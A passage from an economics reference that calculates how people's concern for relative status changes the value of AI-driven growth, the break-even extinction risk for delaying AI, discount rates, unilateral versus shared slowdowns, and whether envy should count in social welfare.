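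To be worthwhile, a five-year wait has to reduce extinction risk by 2.8 percentage points if nobody cares about status, but only by 1.8 points if α is 0.4. Both figures include a small benefit that waiting brings even if AI gets no safer, because any extinction would come five years later. Those five years are worth 4.8 without status and 4.0 with it.

The correction matters more for longer delays, because more growth is at stake. The table shows the highest risk that can remain after the wait if waiting is to be at least as good as adopting today.

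| Length of delay | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 7.2% | 7.6% | 8.2% | 8.9% |
| 10 years | 4.1% | 5.0% | 6.2% | 7.7% |
| 15 years | 0.8% | 2.2% | 4.1% | 6.4% |

*This reference's own calculation, for an AI that carries a 10 percent risk if adopted today.*

If waiting could remove the risk completely, it would be worth waiting up to 16 years without the status correction and more than 23 years with α = 0.4.

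A more patient planner needs a smaller improvement in safety to justify a five-year delay, because the delay takes away a smaller fraction of the gain. If utility is discounted at only 1 percent a year, the break-even risk for a five-year delay is 7.9 percent without status and 8.4 percent with it.

With a curvature of 2, the 10 percent risk is above the cutoff, so waiting five years beats adopting today even if the risk doesn't fall, and status can't change that decision. If today's risk is 3 percent instead, the wait must lower it to 2.3 percent to break even without status. With α = 0.4, the wait must lower it to 2.7 percent under the difference comparison and 2.4 percent under the ratio comparison.

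### Postponed medical gains

Suppose that AI also halves mortality, from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent. During a five-year wait, 4.9 percent of the people now alive would die, compared with 2.5 percent if AI arrived today and went well. Subtracting the status share of growth hardly reduces this loss from delay.

| What the delay postpones | Cost, α = 0 | Cost, α = 0.4 | Break-even risk, α = 0 | Break-even risk, α = 0.4 |
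|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster growth | 19.0 | 11.4 | 7.2% | 8.2% |
| Halved mortality | 11.7 | 10.8 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Both | 45.5 | 31.1 | 5.1% | 5.9% |

*This reference's own calculation, for a five-year delay and a 10 percent risk today, with logarithmic utility.*

Postponing both costs more than the two separate costs added together, because people who live longer have more time to benefit from the growth.

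With α = 0.4, the delay now has to remove 4.1 percentage points of risk instead of 1.8. That is more than the 2.8 points needed when AI brought only growth and nobody cared about status. A planner who subtracts status but ignores medicine will therefore underestimate the cost of delay by more than one who ignores both.

How much medical progress a delay would postpone depends on which AI systems it covers. A pause on training the most capable models might leave narrower drug-discovery systems in use, which would remove much of the cost of delay in the last row. The assumption that mortality would halve as soon as society adopts AI is also optimistic, because clinical trials and the training of doctors take years. The further away a benefit is, the less present value is lost by postponing it.

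### Three discount rates

The delay example discounts utility at a fixed rate. Cost-benefit studies more often discount consumption directly, and status can change the rate they should use. Johansson-Stenman and Sterner compare three rates:

- The conventional or Ramsey rate, named after the economist Frank Ramsey, is the rate of pure time preference plus private curvature multiplied by the growth rate. It allows for a person getting richer but ignores the fact that everyone else is getting richer too.
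- The private rate is the one a person would use who expects others' consumption to grow and wants to keep up with them.
- The social rate also counts the status that each person's extra consumption takes from others.

The private rate is below the Ramsey rate if people want more for themselves when others have more. Someone whose neighbours will be richer in 20 years has more reason to want money then, and so discounts it less.

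The social rate equals the private rate unless α changes over time. If α rises, the social rate is higher than the private rate, as in the earlier discussion of saving.

The social rate is also below the Ramsey rate if two further conditions hold, at least one of them strictly. First, people must dislike or be indifferent to uncertainty about how much others will consume. Second, each further rise in others' consumption must take at least as much extra consumption of one's own to offset as the last one did. When α is also rising, the private rate is the lowest of the three and the Ramsey rate the highest.

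Johansson-Stenman and Sterner illustrate the size of the gap with two well-known positions on climate policy. The *Stern Review*'s 1.4 percent is a Ramsey rate, based on time preference of 0.1 percent, a curvature of 1 and growth of 1.3 percent. The economist Martin Weitzman discussed a case with time preference of 2 percent, a curvature of 2 and growth of 2 percent, which gives 6 percent. With α = 0.4, their formula implies these social rates:

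| Assumptions | Ramsey rate | Social rate, ratio comparison | Social rate, difference comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Weitzman | 6.0% | 5.2% | 4.4% |

*This reference's own calculation from Johansson-Stenman and Sterner's formula.*

Even the smaller changes in the discount rate matter over a century. With continuous discounting, a $1 million benefit in 100 years is worth about $2,500 today at 6 percent, $5,500 at 5.2 percent and $12,300 at 4.4 percent. Johansson-Stenman and Sterner conclude that the gap between the social and Ramsey rates could exceed one or two percentage points.

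For climate policy, a lower discount rate favours acting early, because the benefits of protection come late. With AI, the effect is less obvious. Faster growth and survival both bring most of their benefits late, so a lower rate raises the value of both.

The correction is also easy to misapply. Status gives no reason to change the 2 percent rate in the delay example, which discounts utility. Status affects the consumption discount rate through shared curvature, which the utility function already includes. With logarithmic utility, ratio comparisons and a constant α, all three consumption discount rates equal 2 percent plus the growth rate, or 12 percent a year after adoption. In that case, the only correction is to multiply the gain of 200 by 0.6, which gives 120.

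### If α rises, late gains are worth less

The extra discount from a rising α is larger when growth is fast. In each year, the social rate exceeds the private rate by

yearly rise in α / (1 − α).

Suppose α is 0.4 and rises by 0.03 for each unit of ln c, the smaller of the two increases the Ethiopian survey suggested. If consumption grows at 2 percent a year, α rises by 0.0006 a year and the gap between the rates is 0.1 percentage points. If consumption grows at 10 percent, the gap is 0.5 points. AI-driven growth would bring people sooner to consumption levels where status has a larger share.

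This lowers the cost of a delay. A society that waits five years will have about a third less consumption at every later date than if it had started at once. Most of that missing consumption lies decades ahead, when people are already much richer. If α rises from 0.4 to 0.6 at the rate above and then stays there, the cost of the five-year delay falls from 11.4 to 9.3, and the break-even risk rises from 8.2 to 8.6 percent. If α instead falls to 0.2 at the same rate, the cost is 13.5 and the break-even risk is 7.9 percent.

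Johansson-Stenman and Sterner think the evidence favours a rising α but call it inconclusive. Graafland's later study of 101 countries points to a falling α. For a five-year delay, whether α rises or falls matters less than its starting value. The break-even risk ranges from 7.9 to 8.6 percent across the rising and falling paths, compared with 7.6 to 8.9 percent for constant values of α between 0.2 and 0.6.

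### Slowing together and slowing alone

A delay costs 40 percent less than its private value only if everyone slows down together. Each person then consumes less than they could have, but so do the people they compare themselves with.

Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman (2013), in *State-Variable Public Goods and Social Comparisons over Time*, find that whether people pay alone or together also matters for public goods that build up over time, such as a stable climate. When people say what they would each pay if others paid too, their answers need no adjustment for status.

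This rule fails when people also compare themselves with what others had in the past. A shared slowdown doesn't lower last year's standard of living, so people who measure themselves against it lose some of the satisfaction of being ahead. In that case, the 40 percent reduction is somewhat too large.

Now suppose that one country delays AI by five years while the others go ahead. As with growth in one country alone, status cancels only among residents. If they make a fraction h of their comparisons at home, the delay costs them 1 − hα of its private value. With α = 0.4, the five-year delay from the example costs:

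- 11.4 if all countries delay, or if nobody compares themselves with foreigners
- 13.3 if a quarter of comparisons are with people abroad
- 19.0, the full private value, if all comparisons are with people abroad

The last figure also applies to a single person or a small group of investors who give up AI's gains while everyone around them receives them. For a whole country it is an upper limit, as long as people care at all how they compare with others in their own country. These figures assume that the country stays five years behind permanently. It might instead catch up by copying what others have built, which would reduce the loss.

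Aronsson and colleagues review evidence that international comparisons are becoming more important. One study they cite found that people were less satisfied with their lives the further their country's average income was below that of the richest country in the region, and that this link had strengthened over time. Another found that Europeans without internet access cared less about comparing incomes, while those who watched more than an hour of television on weekdays cared more. If AI makes some countries visibly much richer than others, people may compare themselves more with people abroad, and a country that slows down alone will then lose more by doing so.

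Their model also shows why governments that respond to their residents' concern for status will usually fail to choose what is best for the world. Each government counts the status losses that its residents impose on one another but ignores the effects on foreigners. In the example where a quarter of comparisons are with foreigners, a government that delays alone counts a cost of 13.3. If there are two countries of equal size whose residents make comparisons in the same way, foreigners gain 1.9 in status from the delay, so the cost to the two countries together is 11.4.

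For a company, losing rank matters less than losing business. A laboratory that slows down alone loses customers and investors to its rivals. Society loses much less, because those rivals serve most of the customers. But society may also gain little safety, since the rivals will not have slowed down.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies write that companies and countries face intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing the whole frontier.

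Some companies do slow down alone, though briefly. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. If all laboratories waited six weeks and AI-driven growth began six weeks later as a result, a risk of 10 percent would have to fall only to 9.94 percent to justify the pause without the status correction, or to 9.96 percent with α = 0.4. Subtracting status hardly matters for a pause this short, because so little is lost by waiting.

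Larger shared slowdowns are now under discussion. In late November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that laboratories agree to limit how smart superintelligence may become and require safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Anthropic responded to a related proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist by publishing comparable data and offering to work on shared measures (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The delay calculation applies to decisions like these, but the full reduction for status applies only if the limits bind everyone.

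### When going slower is not safer

The delay example assumes that the world is perfectly safe during the delay, an assumption Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticize in older models. They argue that faster progress may help us escape existing dangers.

An earlier draft of their paper, from December 2024, explains how. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the term "state risk" for the risk of living at a certain level of technology, for example in a world with nuclear weapons and no good way to stop an engineered pandemic. Each year at that level carries some chance of catastrophe, so the total risk depends on how long society stays there. If every kind of technology advances faster, society spends less time at each dangerous level. If progress stops and the yearly risk never falls, catastrophe is eventually certain, however small that risk is.

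In the worked example, the yearly risk is 0.1 percent today and still rising, and humanity has about a 65 percent chance of surviving in the long run. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because it would skip the risk society would otherwise face in those years.

Growth can also make societies more willing to pay for safety, because the value of a year of life rises with consumption. Under a sensible government, the yearly risk of catastrophe therefore rises with technology at first and then falls, and faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner.

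Subtracting status affects this second argument in two opposing ways. It makes shared consumption less valuable compared with survival, so spending on safety should begin earlier. But it may also lower curvature. In the model, humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if curvature is above 1, and the worked example uses 1.5. If that figure describes private choices and α is 0.4, the shared curvature is 1.3 under the ratio comparison but 0.9 under the difference comparison. At 0.9, society gives up consumption for safety too slowly to prevent an eventual catastrophe, even under the policy the planner considers best.

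The December 2025 version concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. However, according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest rate has an upper limit if danger rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments, though it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

Below the safest growth rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. Subtracting status shrinks the gain in consumption but not the gain in safety, so speeding up is right for any α. The correction can change the decision only above that rate, where faster growth increases both consumption and danger.

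To add state risk to the delay example, suppose the world faces a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction without AI, and that AI would end this risk if it goes well. Waiting five years then exposes everyone to an additional risk of about 0.5 percent. The break-even risk from AI falls from 7.2 to 6.7 percent without status, and from 8.2 to 7.7 percent with α = 0.4. State risk therefore offsets about half of the one-point difference that status makes.

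For AI, much of the danger may come from the act of building and releasing new systems, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk. Suppose the yearly danger is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). Going half as fast takes twice as long, so the total risk from reaching a given level of technology is proportional to

speed^(ζ − 1).

If ζ is 1, as in Jones's models, speed does not change the total risk. Developing the same technology at half the speed halves that risk if ζ is 2 and raises it by 41 percent if ζ is 0.5. A higher ζ is plausible if researchers need time to learn from one system before they build the next.

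Popular accounts sometimes fail to distinguish the two kinds of risk. *AI acceleration*, from Faster, please!, argues that if safe AI takes ten steps, completing them in five years instead of 20 means less exposure to danger. This is true if the danger grows with the time spent at each step. But if the danger comes from taking the steps, all ten must still be taken at either speed, and hurrying may make each one more dangerous.

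Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument for speed also concerns technological progress in general, while the proposals for AI would slow only one technology. In one of their examples, danger grows with technology but safety improves only with time. Speeding up technology alone can then reduce a positive chance of survival to zero. Delaying AI makes most sense in the reverse situation, where safety work continues while the most capable systems are delayed. If the delay also stops safety researchers from studying those systems, it may barely reduce the risk.

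They also assume that governments respond well to danger. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion of an early draft, Carl Shulman objected that fear of falling behind a rival can drive a country to spend on war and dangerous technology however rich it is. Greater wealth would then do little to improve safety, because each country's rivals would be richer too.

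## Whose gains and losses of status should count

When Ana gets a raise, Ben loses 40 because he falls behind her. The correction so far counts that loss in full. Some economists and philosophers would call the loss envy and leave it out, so whether to discount AI-driven growth for status is partly an ethical question.

### Three ways to count

Ana and Ben each value the raise at 100, of which 40 is status. If both get it, a planner could add up the result under one of three rules:

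- full count: all feelings about rank matter. Each person gains 100 − 40 = 60.
- absolute only: feelings about rank don't matter at all. Each person gains the 60 that comes from what the money buys.
- no envy: pleasure in one's own rank matters, but distress at other people's success doesn't. Each person gains 100.

The full-count and absolute-only rules both multiply the private value by 1 − α, while the no-envy rule makes no correction. The first two rules give identical results when people are alike. Under the difference comparison, c − αz equals (1 − α)c + α(c − z), where the last term is the status part. If everyone consumes the same amount, that term is zero before and after growth, so deleting it changes nothing. The corrected cutoffs for identical people therefore hold under both the full-count and absolute-only rules.

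Research on taxes shows a similar agreement. *Paternalism against Veblen* (Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2018) compares a government that respects people's concern for relative consumption with one that doesn't, and finds that the best income tax rules are often very similar and sometimes identical. In the example, both kinds of government would correct Ana's incentive by 40. One using the full count would want her to pay for the loss of 40 she causes Ben, while one using the absolute-only rule would want her to ignore the 40 she hopes to gain in rank.

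The two rules can differ when people compare themselves with foreigners. In the earlier example of a country that delays AI alone for five years, a quarter of comparisons were with people abroad, and residents lost 13.3 from the delay. Under the absolute-only rule their loss is 11.4, the same as the two countries' combined loss under the full count. Aronsson and colleagues find something similar in their growth model, where competing national governments that give no weight to rank may have reason to choose what is best for the world.

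### The case for leaving envy out

The economist John Harsanyi wanted social welfare to rest on people's own preferences, but Aronsson and colleagues report that in 1977 he proposed disregarding those based on sadism, resentment or malice. They note that concern for relative consumption can be read as envy, which several authors would exclude for the same reason.

*A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) describes an example by the economist Amartya Sen that supports such exclusions. In one society, the government takes money from a rich person and gives it to a poor one. In another, it lets the poor person torture the rich one for pleasure. Suppose each person's utility is the same in both societies. A planner who looks only at utility has to judge the two societies equally good, which few people would accept. If the source of a person's pleasure can affect whether it should count,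 the same can be true of distress, and Ben's annoyance looks like a poor reason to deny Ana a raise.

But the no-envy rule excludes only people's distress at others' gains and still counts their pleasure in being ahead, though both feelings come from the same comparison. Someone who enjoys being above the average will mind when the average rises. The pleasure is also sometimes no more innocent than the distress. In Imas and Madarász's experiments, people paid more for a T-shirt when others were barred from buying one.

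The rule also counts pleasure that nobody feels. If Ana and Ben get their raises on the same day, neither ever moves ahead, yet the planner records 40 units of status for each. Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* lists social status among the things people want, but adds that they want to actually have these things and would not be content with the illusion of having them.

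Harsanyi's theory also gives some support to the absolute-only rule. He would judge people's interests by their informed preferences, the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts and used them properly. He warns that status seeking can displace activities that people would value more if they were informed in this way. This is a reason to discount some of the desire for rank, though he doesn't suggest that a well-informed person would have none.

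The most serious problem with the no-envy rule is that it can favour a policy that makes everyone worse off. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, whose argument Chang discusses, think this can happen under any standard that looks beyond people's utility. In Jones's main case, for example, if α is 0.5, the first year of AI brings each person a gain of 0.05 years of consumption and an expected loss of 0.06, so everyone would be better off without it. The no-envy rule counts the gain as 0.10, so it favours going ahead.

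Chang argues that a theory of fairness can avoid this by giving priority to unanimous preferences. Objectionable preferences would then be excluded only when people's interests conflict. Identical people who gain equally from AI have no such conflict, so a planner who followed this advice would apply the full correction to shared growth, even if the planner had no sympathy for envy. The exclusion would still matter if one person gained and another didn't.

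### When falling behind does real harm

Some losses from falling behind have little to do with envy. Sen (1983), in *Poor, Relatively Speaking*, distinguishes having less than others from being absolutely worse off as a result. He takes an example from Adam Smith, who wrote that custom had made leather shoes a necessity in England, where even the poorest respectable person would be ashamed to appear in public without them. The need to appear in public without shame is absolute, because it doesn't depend on how ashamed others are, but meeting it takes more goods in a richer society.

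Sen also gives examples that don't involve shame. Where most families own cars, public transport may be poor, so a family without a car finds it harder to get around than it would in a poorer country. Where most people have refrigerators, shops may change in ways that make it hard to live without one. Similarly, if employers and schools came to assume that everyone had a capable AI assistant, people without one could lose opportunities they have now, even if they didn't mind what others owned.

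A planner who ignores envy should still count the practical disadvantages of lower rank. Suppose Ben loses 40 when Ana gets a raise, 15 from practical disadvantages and 25 from his feelings about rank. If both get the raise, the no-envy rule now gives each 100 − 15 = 85, while the full-count and absolute-only rules still give 60. In Jones's model, with v = 6 and 10 percent growth, the highest yearly extinction risk at which AI is worth starting is then 1.4 percent under the no-envy rule, compared with 1.7 percent without any correction and 1 percent under the other two rules.

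It is unclear how far this argument extends up the income scale. Sen thinks it would be absurd to call someone poor for being able to buy only one Cadillac a day when others could buy two. But Peacock (2017), in *An Embarrassment of Riches and a Surplus of Shame*, argues that Sen's own approach allows for an "affluent poor". If AI multiplied consumption many times over, taking part in ordinary life might require things we now consider luxuries. Most of the evidence on α can't separate this kind of need from a wish to be ahead of others.

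### When the gains are unequal

The full-count and absolute-only rules can produce very different results when incomes differ. Suppose a country has five people, who all compare their consumption with the national average. Four are workers who consume 50 each, and the fifth owns an AI company and consumes 300, so the average is 100. AI adds 50 to total consumption and raises the average to 110.

In the first version, most of the gain goes to the poor: each worker gets 12 more and the owner gets 2. In the second, each worker gets 1 and the owner gets 46. With logarithmic utility, ratio comparisons and α = 0.4, a person's benefit is

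0.6 × Δ ln c + 0.4 × (Δ ln c − Δ ln z).

The first term is the absolute gain and the second is the status effect. In the table, one point is roughly what a person would gain from consuming 1 percent more while everyone else's consumption stayed the same.

| Who gets most of the gain | Part of the benefit | Each worker | Owner | All five people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | Absolute | 12.9 | 0.4 | 52.0 |
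| | Status | 4.8 | −3.5 | 15.6 |
| | Total | 17.7 | −3.1 | 67.6 |
| Owner | Absolute | 1.2 | 8.6 | 13.3 |
| | Status | −3.0 | 1.9 | −10.2 |
| | Total | −1.8 | 10.5 | 3.1 |

*This reference's own calculation.*

If the workers get most of the gain, status adds to its value, because four people move closer to the average and only one loses status. If the owner gets most of it, status cancels about three quarters of the absolute gain, and each worker ends up worse off despite being able to buy slightly more.

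The table shows the highest risk of extinction in AI's first year at which AI would be worth starting, assuming that it brings these gains in that year and that v is 6 for someone who consumes the average amount. The middle column is for growth that raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent.

| Rule | Workers get most | Everyone gains 10% | Owner gets most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full count | 2.4% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
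| Absolute only | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| No envy | 3.1% | 1.7% | 0.8% |

*This reference's own calculation.*

Even under the no-envy rule, the acceptable risk is about four times as high when the workers get most of the gain, because extra consumption does more good for someone who has little. Counting status in full raises the ratio to more than 20.

Excluding envy raises the total much more when the gains go to the owner. In the version that favours the workers, ignoring the owner's distress at their progress would raise the total only from 67.6 to 71.5. In the other version, ignoring the workers' distress would raise it from 3.1 to 18.4.

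If the owner got the extra 46 and the workers got nothing, the total under the full count would be −3.3. A planner using that rule would turn down the extra wealth even if it carried no risk and left nobody with less to consume. Turning it down seems wrong if the workers are merely envious, but is easier to accept if the owner's spending makes housing or good schools harder for them to reach. Robert Frank has argued that parents may need to keep up with local spending to live near good schools. When the gains are very unequal, a planner therefore needs to know why people mind falling behind as well as how much they mind.

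The result also depends on whether workers compare themselves with the owner. If workers compare themselves only with other workers, and owners only with other owners, status gains and losses cancel within each group, and the full-count figures equal those in the absolute-only row. In a 2014 draft of *Paternalism against Veblen*, Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman show a similar result for taxes. When governments face no limits on how they redistribute, the two kinds of government can use the same formulas for marginal tax rates if people compare themselves only with their own type. The formulas also match if everyone is equally positional and compares with the average.

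People in the Finnish experiment reacted to their rank within their occupation but not to their national rank, so a worker may care less about an AI billionaire's new house than about a colleague's. If so, the full count would reduce the value of unequal growth by less than the five-person example suggests.

### Growth for people in poverty

The working value of α, 0.4, comes mainly from richer countries. Using it for people like the Ethiopian farmers, whose α was much lower, could understate what growth is worth to them. If a farmer's α is 0.1, shared growth is worth 90 percent of its private value. A planner who assumes 0.4 would count only 60 percent and miss a third of the benefit.

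The error can also be large for the world as a whole, because each unit of consumption matters more to poor people. Suppose half the population consumes a tenth as much as the other half, and α is 0.1 for the poor half and 0.4 for the rich half. People compare themselves only with others in their own half, and everyone's consumption rises by 1 percent. With logarithmic utility, the rise has the same private value for a poor person as for a rich one, so 75 percent of the total private value remains. With a curvature of 2, the rise is worth ten times as much to the poor person, and 87 percent remains. Using an α of 0.4 for everyone gives 60 percent in both cases.

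Sen's account suggests another reason α might be low in poor communities, which is that taking part in village life requires few goods. Sen also objects to measuring poverty purely by comparison with others, because such a measure tends to discount gains shared by everyone. Under it, a famine that hit everyone equally might not count as a rise in poverty.

The low values may also apply to money that poor people receive from abroad. *Does Positional Concern Matter in Poor Societies?* (2012) found very little concern for rank among farmers in northern Ethiopia when the extra income came from aid projects. If governments used some of the wealth from AI to support people in such places, status effects would cancel little of the benefit.

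The same reasoning doesn't extend to poor people in rich countries. A low income in Addis Ababa and a low income in London can leave people in very different positions relative to those around them. Sen's family without a car lives in a society where most people have one, so falling further behind could seriously harm it. But the German survey found that people who were unhappy with their income were more likely to choose a higher income over a higher rank. A poor person in a rich country could therefore have a low α and still be badly hurt by growth they didn't share in.

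### Comparisons with earlier generations

People may also judge their lives by how their parents or grandparents lived. Everyone can be richer than their parents at the same time, so this comparison could restore some of the value that shared growth loses because people care about status.

There is little direct evidence on how much people compare themselves with other generations. In *Positional Concerns across Generations*, Akay, Martinsson and Tesemma (2025) used survey experiments in urban Ethiopia to study a different link between generations. They found that parents who cared more about relative position tended to have children who did too. The link was mainly with mothers and was stronger for daughters. This suggests that α may persist within families, but a daughter who cares as much about relative position as her mother does may still compare herself only with people her own age.

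Aronsson and colleagues assume that people compare themselves with others' current consumption, and cite earlier work showing that including past consumption doesn't change the general pattern of results. It can still change the numbers. If a fraction k of people's comparisons are with the past, and the past standard stays fixed at how people live today, growth doesn't raise that standard, and a fraction k of the lost value is restored. If α is 0.4 and k is a quarter, growth is worth 70 percent of its private value instead of 60 percent.

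A moving standard of comparison restores less of the discounted value of growth than a fixed one. Suppose people compare themselves with how others lived 30 years earlier. The first generation to live with AI enjoys being far richer than its parents, but its consumption then becomes the standard for its children, so part of the status loss is postponed rather than avoided.

In the one-time gamble with logarithmic utility and 10 percent growth, status without comparisons to the past removes 80 of the 200 units of welfare that AI would add. At a total discount of 2 percent a year, a standard that lags by 30 years restores 0.45k times that loss, or about 9 units if k is a quarter.

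| Fraction of comparisons with the past (k) | Cutoff, compared with today's living standard | Cutoff, compared with 30 years earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| 1/4 | 29.5% | 28.1% |
| 1/2 | 32.0% | 29.5% |
| 1 | 36.4% | 32.1% |

*This reference's own calculation from Jones's model, with α = 0.4.*

People probably compare themselves mostly with others alive now, since those are the lives they see. If so, the cutoff rises by at most a few percentage points. A fixed standard is also hard to maintain for long, because people born 50 years after AI arrives would know today's way of life only from films and family stories.
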